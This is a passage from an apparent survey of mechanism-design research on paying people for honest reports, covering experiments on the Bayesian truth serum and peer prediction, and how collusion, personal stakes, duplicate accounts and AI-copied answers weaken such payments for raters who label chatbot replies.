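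The researchers chose a sample large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect about as large as the gap between 45 and 55 per cent on a yes-or-no question, so a smaller effect is still possible. The items also gave people little reason to lie. People gain nothing by misstating their view of determinism, for example, and the serum can't do much to improve answers that are already honest.

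Schoenegger and Verheyen also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers can change a person's own answers, even without a bonus for honesty. In the arts vote, only the serum groups had to predict how others would vote, so some of the drop from 76 per cent may have come from that extra question.

The second registered report asked 877 people from six English-speaking countries about ten statements they might be embarrassed to agree with, including some about sexism and older people. The researchers expected the serum to increase agreement, but agreement fell. Paying some people part of the bonus halfway through, to show that the promise was real, made no significant difference. Hearing about a truth-telling algorithm may have made people more guarded. It may also have made them think harder and agree less for honest reasons. The researchers had no independent record of participants'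 views to check these explanations against.

### Trick or treat

The main test of peer prediction, *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), took nearly the opposite approach. It showed people exactly what each answer would pay and didn't tell them that honesty was a good strategy. The 1,988 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, played a game as groups of children visiting a house. In each round, the house is one of two equally likely kinds. One kind gives out M&M's 20 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, and both otherwise give gummy bears. Each player secretly receives a sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays according to what the other players claim.

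The first of their payment rules worked like this:

| | The other player claims M&M's | The other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| You claim M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| You claim gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If everyone else is honest, a player does best by being honest too, and expects to earn $0.91 a round. But in the uninformative equilibrium where everyone always claims M&M's, each player gets $1.50. Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of earlier claims, but they couldn't talk. Each player's bonus was their average earnings per round.

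Gao and colleagues tried four such rules and a flat payment:

| Payment rule | Honest players expect | If everyone makes the same claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's pay most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's, 5% with everyone honest |
| Both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, under 4% with everyone honest |
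| A lone dissenter earns more | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
| Full agreement pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
| Flat payment | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest in every round |

Under the second rule, players had no financial reason to prefer one sweet to the other. They seem to have settled on gummy bears because these were slightly more common, at 55 per cent of sweets. In the exit survey, some said they had done so deliberately.

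The last two peer rules were meant to fix the best-known flaw in peer prediction by making the obvious kinds of collusion unstable or unprofitable. They stopped most groups from making identical claims but didn't make people honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to making claims at random, perhaps because the payments were hard to understand. Under the fourth, players earned $0.57 on average, more than the $0.50 they could expect if everyone was honest.

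The flat payment may look better than it should. Players who received it played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the groups differed in more than how they were paid. Honesty also took no effort, since players only had to report the sweet on the screen. As Kong and colleagues point out, a real surveyor would encourage honesty, whereas Gao and colleagues deliberately presented false claims as acceptable. Playing repeatedly with the same partners made it easier for the peer-paid players to settle on a shared answer.

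Gao and colleagues suggest that peer payments may be more useful when honest answers take work. In a later online experiment, people bet on their peers' answers, and the payments encouraged them to make the effort to get information. Such payments could help with paid raters who might otherwise skip the reading, but the experiment doesn't show that they would stop someone who has a reason to lie.

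The multi-task rules, which make constant answers worthless by subtracting agreement on unrelated items, still need a comparable test. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several peer-prediction rules on three million peer assessments from edX, an online course platform, to compare how much the scores varied and how strongly each rule rewarded effort. But the students weren't paid under these rules when they assessed one another, so the simulation can't show whether the payments would have changed their answers.

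### How much to explain

People who had only the payments to guide them became more honest in Weaver and Prelec's third experiment but learned to coordinate in *Trick or Treat*. One likely reason is that Weaver and Prelec fixed their payments in advance, using scores from an earlier group that had mostly answered honestly. Participants who tried different answers found that false claims lost money, and their answers could not change how much each claim paid. In *Trick or Treat*, everyone was experimenting at once, and each player's claims changed what paid best for the others.

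A developer could copy the fixed payments by scoring users against a group of earlier respondents whose answers it trusts. Weaver and Prelec suggest a similar method to save effort, in which a small random group makes the predictions and everyone else only answers. But they would update the scores as new answers came in, so users who exaggerated together could gradually change which answers paid best.

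Explaining the formula might not help either. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a payment rule that in theory rewards people for reporting probabilities truthfully, and found that explaining the incentives made the reports less truthful. That rule scores reports against a real outcome. Peer payments are harder to understand, because the best answer also depends on how other respondents choose to answer.

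Weaver and Prelec likewise warn that a full explanation of the serum could confuse people or encourage them to game it. They recommend telling people only that honesty pays. That may be enough for a single survey, but people who rate chatbot answers every day have many more chances to notice when an honest answer pays badly. Nobody has tested whether the promise would still work on them after months of payments.

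### What respondents stood to gain

The serum worked best when respondents could earn a few cents for a false claim but more for honesty. False recognition fell by 28 to 39 percentage points in those conditions. In the coin experiment, the gain was 4 points out of a possible 7. Among psychologists, admission rates rose by 7 or 8 points on two of ten items. The two registered reports on attitudes found no improvement.

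These temptations were mostly payments for a particular answer, whereas a user who wants a chatbot to share her politics cares about the result itself. Respondents in the survey of psychologists may also have cared about the result, since high rates of admission could embarrass the profession, but the researchers didn't measure this. In the pricing experiment, people's answers set their own pay, but the researchers couldn't tell which answers were honest.

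The arts vote came closest to testing this motive. One group's votes decided what happened to real money, and two other groups had the serum, but no group had both. Frank and colleagues suggest studying Democrats and Republicans who answer questions on a divisive political issue, where each side may want a different result, but they hadn't run that test. None of these experiments paid people for honest labels that would then train an AI system those people used.

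## Whether payments still work when respondents care about the result or collude

Someone who rates answers from a chatbot she uses every day may care more about how it behaves than about a fee. Most theory on truth-telling payments leaves this out. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly make the usual assumption that a report matters to the respondent only through her payment. Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, describe this assumption as common to the earlier work on unverifiable reports.

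The proofs also assume that respondents don't discuss their answers with each other, that somebody else has judged the same item, and that people form their own reactions. All three assumptions can fail when labels steer an AI system.

### The price of outweighing a one-dollar lie

In the bluntness example under the logarithmic rule, honesty raises a user's expected score by 0.059 points if she found the answer too blunt and by 0.057 if she didn't. If a false label would change the chatbot in a way worth a dollar to her, the developer has to offer between $17 and $18 per point to make honesty pay better.

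At that rate, with a constant added so that nobody owes money, a user who says no gets about $12.20 if her peer also says no and nothing if the peer says yes. A user who says yes gets $7.20 either way. The developer pays $7.76 on average to remove an incentive to lie worth one dollar. Even that may not be enough to keep a user who dislikes risk honest. If she didn't mind the answer, an honest no gets her either $12.20 or nothing, while a false yes gets her a certain $7.20 and the chatbot she wants.

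Other payment rules have a similar problem. In the Bayesian market for the same example, honesty earns an expected 1.4 cents for every dollar of the asset's maximum value, so the asset would have to pay $72 times the share of yes answers to outweigh the gain from the same lie.

A lie is worth less when many people's labels count. Suppose a user would value the change at $100 if her label alone decided it, and each of n labels has an equal share of the influence. A lie is then worth $100/n to her:

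| Raters | Value of one lie | Average payment per rater | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | $78 | $776 |
| 100 | $1 | $7.76 | $776 |
| 10,000 | 1 cent | 8 cents | $776 |

The total stays the same because the payment per person falls as fast as the number of people rises. If reading an answer took ten cents' worth of effort, the developer would already have to pay $1.87 per rating, so with 10,000 raters the extra eight cents is trivial. Raters' stakes in the result are therefore a minor problem when the pool is large and everyone acts alone.

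Respondents' stakes in the result are a serious problem when a dozen raters label a rare topic, and a worse one in a personalised system, where no one else's labels dilute the respondent's own. If one answer to a question about her tastes would make a listener's year of music worth $20 more to her, the music service would have to pay $155 on average for an honest answer. It would probably do better to fix its recommendations so that she had no reason to lie.

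One rater's influence can fall more slowly than 1/n. If a majority vote among n raters settles the question and each is equally likely to vote either way, the chance that one vote decides the result falls as 1/√n. With a hundred times as many raters, each lie is then worth a tenth as much, and the total payment needed rises tenfold.

Stakes also differ between people. A campaigner who values the change at $10,000 still gains a dollar from one lie among 10,000 raters. The developer usually can't identify her, so to keep her honest it would have to pay every rater $7.76, or $77,600 in total. A few such lies in a pool of that size do little damage, and it would be cheaper to tolerate them.

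Ghosh and colleagues study respondents who care about privacy. In their example, a survey asks how many professors have AIDS, and a respondent may lie because she fears what the results will reveal. Ordinary peer prediction adds to the problem, because a respondent whose payment depends on one other person's answer can work out that answer from what she receives. Ghosh and colleagues instead score each answer against an average of everyone's answers with random noise added, which hides each person's answer. Under an extra assumption about how the harm from lost privacy shrinks, the total cost of the survey falls towards zero as more people take part. This method could suit ratings of sensitive chatbot conversations, but it doesn't help with a user who wants to push the average in a particular direction.

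### Deducting what the respondent gains

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes payments that cancel an expert's stake in the decision rather than outweigh it. In its example, a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall asks a weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, for the chance of rain.

Suppose the mayor picks the hall if the forecast chance of rain is 50 per cent or more, and that this choice is worth $100 to the forecaster. The mayor pays her $1,000 minus $1,000 times the squared error of her forecast. She thinks the chance of rain is 40 per cent. Reporting 50 per cent lowers her expected fee by only $10 and wins her the $100, so she exaggerates.

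Under a compensation rule, the mayor deducts $100 from the fee whenever the ceremony goes to the hall. The deduction cancels the forecaster's gain, so only the reward for accuracy remains. She doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, as long as she trusts the mayor to make the right deduction for the chosen venue. Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting consists of a proper scoring rule minus the expert's gain from the decision.

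The mayor has to know the size of that gain. If she guesses $80, $20 of the stake remains, and a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is between about 36 and 50 per cent will exaggerate it. Boutilier shows that the damage is limited, because these forecasts lie near the threshold, where the mayor cares least about which venue she picks. A large deduction can also leave the forecaster owing money, so she may refuse to give a forecast at all.

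A developer could use a peer's report in place of the weather, but it would still need to know each user's stake, which is as hard to verify as her taste. A user asked about her stake would have a reason to understate it, because a smaller stated stake means a smaller deduction. Boutilier also advises consulting experts whose interests are small or match one's own. This makes sense for forecasting rain, but a developer who wants to know what users like can't exclude everyone who cares what the chatbot is like.

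The charges proposed by Sun and colleagues avoid this difficulty, though they are hard to use with millions of people. The provider doesn't need to know the stakes beforehand, and the groups' tastes don't need to be correlated. Sun and colleagues also prove that honesty remains nearly optimal if the reported values contain small errors. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, payment rules for people who label chatbot answers often extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, as these charges do.

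### Why no finite payment removes every exaggeration

When respondents can report any value on a scale, having a stake in the result always leaves them some room to lie. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) explains this with the example of a city that asks experts how likely a severe storm is before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers.

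Suppose a city spends $10 million times the average forecast of ten experts, and one expert receives 0.1 per cent of the spending through a construction firm. Each percentage point she adds to her forecast is worth $10 to her. The city pays her $5,000 minus $5,000 times her squared error. The average penalty for exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration, so adding one point costs her only 50 cents. She does best by adding ten points, which gains her $100 and costs her $50. If the city doubles the payment, she adds five points. However large the payment, she still does best by exaggerating slightly, because a small enough exaggeration gains her more than it costs.

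Wüthrich and colleagues prove a general version, in which no payment rule can guarantee a smaller distortion of the decision than roughly:

(γ / β) · (ℓ² / n)

Here γ is the combined size of the experts' outside interests, β the city's budget for paying them, ℓ how strongly spending responds to the average forecast, and n the number of experts. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic terms, and the guarantee is for the worst combination of beliefs. The paper also gives a payment rule that comes close to this limit for a family of decision rules. It concentrates payments where a change in the forecasts would affect the decision most.

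The city can reduce the distortion by spending more on the experts, responding less to their forecasts, or consulting more experts. Consulting more experts helps less than the formula suggests. With a fixed budget, each expert earns less and has less reason to prepare a good forecast. And if every new expert has an outside interest of the same size, γ grows as fast as n and the limit doesn't fall.

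Yes-or-no labels are easier to protect from a user who cares about the result, because she can't exaggerate slightly. If she lies, she loses the whole reward for honesty, so a large enough payment can stop her if the developer knows an upper limit on how much she stands to gain from lying. Ratings from 1 to 100 are more like the storm forecasts, since they leave room for small exaggerations.

The city can also check its experts, because it eventually finds out whether there was a storm. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no peer-prediction model that deals with outside interests. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) studies AI agents whose interests are coupled, and takes a step in that direction by adding a peer score whose size the designer can adjust. The score can deter lying only if every false report implies a different prediction about the other agents'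 reports than the true one does. The agents also have to report at the same time, before seeing one another's answers.

### When enough people push the same way

Peer payments reward respondents for predicting what other people report, so a group that lies changes which answer pays best for everyone else. Suppose some users say yes to every question about bluntness because they want a gentler chatbot. A user who didn't mind an answer would normally put the chance that her peer says yes at 33.3 per cent. If she knows that 12 per cent of users belong to the campaign, she puts it at about 41.5 per cent, the point where saying yes starts to pay better than answering honestly. With a larger campaign, the developer's payments would reward honest users for saying yes too.

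Even a smaller campaign, with 6 per cent of users taking part, roughly halves the reward for an honest no, so the developer has to pay twice as much to outweigh the same temptation. The developer could correct its forecasts if it knew how many users were taking part, but those users have no reason to tell it.

A group also has more to gain from lying than its members do separately. Suppose 20 of 100 raters want the same change and each values it at $100. A lie is worth $1 to the person who tells it but $20 to the group, since all 20 benefit. If the members can enforce the plan, perhaps by sharing screenshots or money, the developer has to offset a $20 gain from each lie, and the average payment rises from $7.76 to $155. If they can't, each member is better off taking the payment for honesty and leaving the lying to the others. Groups of strangers may therefore be less dangerous than their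 size suggests, unless the members enjoy taking part.

Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, worked out which colluding groups a payment rule can resist. In their example, clients rate a plumber who is probably good. Good plumbers satisfy 90 per cent of clients and bad ones 15 per cent. A client who complains gets $2.62 if another client also complains, and a client who praises the plumber gets $1.54 if another client also praises him. Honest clients average about $1.41, so they could nearly double their pay by all complaining.

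Their remedy is to compare each client's report with three others and pay more than a token amount only when exactly three of the four agree and the client is among them. Unanimous reports earn almost nothing. Even a good plumber occasionally disappoints someone, so honest reports sometimes split three to one, which never happens when clients all say the same thing. If one of the four clients is honest and the others can't pay each other, honesty is the only equilibrium, at least among strategies without random choices.

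A stronger guarantee would make honesty the best choice for each colluder whatever the other colluders report. Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment rule can provide this once more than half of all respondents collude, because the colluders can then submit enough reports to offset the honest ones. They generated 5,000 random problems with 5 to 25 respondents and calculated the cheapest payments for each. They found payments that resisted the largest colluding group the theory allows in over 95 per cent of cases. Resisting collusion cost almost nothing when less than a third of the respondents colluded, but the cost rose so steeply above that share that most of the rules became impractical.

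When people collude matters even more than how many do. These results hold when people agree on a plan before they experience the product. If they share their experiences afterwards but before reporting, no payment rule can make honesty strictly better. Suppose a client already knows what the other three will report. The rule would have to pay her more for praise if she was satisfied and more for a complaint if she wasn't. But the payment depends only on the reports, and the other three are the same in both cases, so it can't do both. Raters who discuss a chatbot's answers in a group chat before they submit their ratings are in this position.

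### Duplicate accounts and bought ratings

One person with many accounts can collude without the risk that another member will defect. She collects every account's earnings and can decide what each account reports after she has seen the product.

Peer comparison can still work when respondents collude. Jurca and Faltings show that one honest report is enough in principle, even if one person controls all the others. Their rule treats the number of positive reports from her accounts as a forecast of the honest report and pays her with a proper scoring rule. In the plumber example, they found workable payments even when one client controlled five of the six reports, but the payments were much higher than when she controlled three. In their simulations, costs grew exponentially once one person held more than half the accounts.

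Their model assumes that each account reflects a separate experience of the product. Someone who opens fifty accounts after a single conversation with a chatbot has only one experience to report, so it isn't clear what fifty honest ratings from her would be. A developer can reduce this problem by verifying accounts or by letting only long-standing users take part, but either measure would also exclude some honest newcomers.

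The payments also have to exceed what the liar gains elsewhere. Jurca and Faltings mention writers who posted fake Amazon reviews to promote their own books or damage competing ones, techniques for pushing songs up the charts, and fake hotel reviews on TripAdvisor. Losing a two-dollar fee would hardly deter a writer who sells a few hundred extra copies by lying. These cases come from reports published between 1999 and 2007. Jurca and Faltings still saw a high level of honest reviewing at that time, but they expected manipulation to grow as more people realised what they could gain.

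People can also manipulate markets that pay for accuracy. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), whom Wüthrich and colleagues cite, found that manipulated prices in prediction markets could persist for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders and little volume.

A company can also buy reports from people who have no stake of their own. This is the one case where Wüthrich and colleagues find that a finite budget can eliminate the problem. Suppose the construction firm offers an expert a share of whatever the city spends on barriers. The firm pays that share on all the spending, including what the city would have spent anyway, but gains only from the increase. If the city pays its experts enough for accuracy, the firm's gain from the increase is too small to cover the bribe, so the firm doesn't offer one.

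Suppose, in the earlier example, that the true average forecast is 30 per cent, so the city would spend $3 million, and that the firm earns 10 per cent of any spending. A bribe would pay off if the city's maximum payments to its ten experts total $50,000, but not if they exceed about $167,000. Larger payments deter the bribe here only because it depends on total spending. A firm that instead paid raters a fixed sum for each favourable label would avoid paying for results it would have got anyway. The developer would then have to make raters lose more by lying than the firm offers them.

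Paying people to rate can also help less directly. Jurca and Faltings cite evidence that Amazon ratings of books and CDs were mostly very good or very bad, although opinions of the same items in controlled experiments were spread around the middle. People with moderate views often didn't bother to post. A fee that covers the effort would bring in some of them, which would reduce the share of ratings that comes from a committed group. The fee would also attract people with duplicate accounts, so the developer would have to check accounts before paying.

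### An answer that only one person has seen

Peer prediction needs a second report, but a chatbot often writes a reply for one user, and nobody else rates it. Comparing that user's rating with a rating of an unrelated reply doesn't work. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes tools for doing economic theory with language models, gives an example of a similar failure. One of its methods produced a payment meant to make graders report honestly. It scored each grader against a figure built to be independent of her impression, so she could learn nothing about the figure from her impression and could do at least as well by always giving the same grade. A reviewer within the system rejected the design.

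The developer could instead pair a user with someone who rated a similar reply. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the two replies are equally likely to strike people as too blunt, and that otherwise they are unrelated. A user who found her reply too blunt now sees a 45 per cent chance that her peer will say yes, down from 50. That is above the cut-off of 41.5 per cent, so honesty still earns her more, but only by 0.024 points. To outweigh a one-dollar gain from lying, the developer has to offer $41 per point, which raises the average payment from $7.76 to nearly $18.

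If the chance of a good match falls below 15 per cent, the user who found her reply too blunt expects fewer than 41.5 per cent of her peers to say yes, and answering honestly costs her money. The developer could move the cut-off, but it would have to know how good the matches are. If it doesn't, it may penalise complaints without realising it. Good matches probably exist for replies to a common question but not for advice about one user's divorce.

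The developer could also ask a few other people to rate the reply. But many users wouldn't want others to read a private conversation, and the raters would lack the context that made the reply seem blunt or kind. Outsiders are often poor judges of what someone else felt, so the developer would learn less from their ratings about the user's own, and the payments would again have to be higher.

A developer might compare a user only with people who share her tastes, because their reactions predict hers better. But if the developer groups users by how they describe themselves, a user can choose her peers by misdescribing her tastes. Grouping users by their past ratings instead requires assuming that those ratings were honest.

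More sophisticated payment rules still need another person's report for comparison. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the most common ways of making constant answers unprofitable require many similar tasks. Their own market works for a single question, but it needs a large pool of informed people who can all give an opinion on it. When only one person can give a label, removing her reason to lie seems more promising than looking for someone to compare her with.

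### Raters who ask the same AI

Even when many raters judge a reply, they may not have formed their own views. A rater can paste the reply into an AI system, ask whether it is too blunt and copy the answer. If others do the same, they will all agree, and most payment rules will treat their agreement as evidence of honesty.

These raters agree because they all rely on the same easy signal, as did the evaluators who graded essays by their grammar. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016) describes this problem for irrelevant signals. An AI's verdict is often relevant, and then copying it is profitable even if no other rater copies it.

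Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule subtracts raters' agreement on unrelated replies from their agreement on the same reply. In the bluntness example, honest raters earn 0.08 each. Suppose an AI can distinguish replies that bother 60 per cent of people from those that bother 20 per cent, and labels only the first group too blunt. A lone rater who copies it agrees with an honest peer 70 per cent of the time on the same reply and 50 per cent of the time on different ones, so she earns 0.20. She earns more than an honest rater because the AI's labels predict her peers' answers better than her own reaction does. If everyone copies the AI, they each earn 0.50.

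Honesty is therefore no longer an equilibrium once raters can consult such an AI. In this example, copying the AI's answers pays better than honesty if the AI classifies more than 70 per cent of replies correctly, and copying also saves the rater from reading the replies. Hidden test questions with obvious answers wouldn't catch a rater who copies, because the AI would usually get those right.

The damage may be hard to see in the data. If everyone copies a perfect AI, the majority verdict on every reply stays the same as with honest raters, and the labels look cleaner. But the disagreement disappears, so the developer no longer learns that 40 per cent of people didn't mind a reply in the first group, or that 20 per cent disliked one in the second. If the AI has a bias, such as a preference for agreeable replies, the developer will train that bias into its model and believe that people wanted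 it.

Copying also undermines the market proposed by Srinivasan and colleagues, which relies on the last participant being well informed. Their proof assumes that participants' information is independent given the truth. A hundred forecasts copied from one AI contain about as much information as one forecast, so the last participant is a poor stand-in for the truth.

The developer could also get the AI's verdict and reward raters only for agreement that the verdict doesn't explain. For instance, it could apply Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule separately to the replies that the AI calls too blunt. Raters who copied the verdict would give the same answer to all of these and earn nothing. But in the example, honest raters would earn nothing either. Each reply in this group bothers exactly 60 per cent of people, so one person's reaction no longer helps predict another's.

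The repair works only if people share reactions that the AI misses. If the replies it labels too blunt bother either 50 or 70 per cent of people, honest ratings of those replies earn 0.02 on average and copied ones still earn nothing. Since 0.02 is a quarter of the original reward, the developer would need to raise its payments to give raters the same reason to read. The developer would also have to know which AI the raters were using, because if they all switched to another one, they could again be paid for copying.
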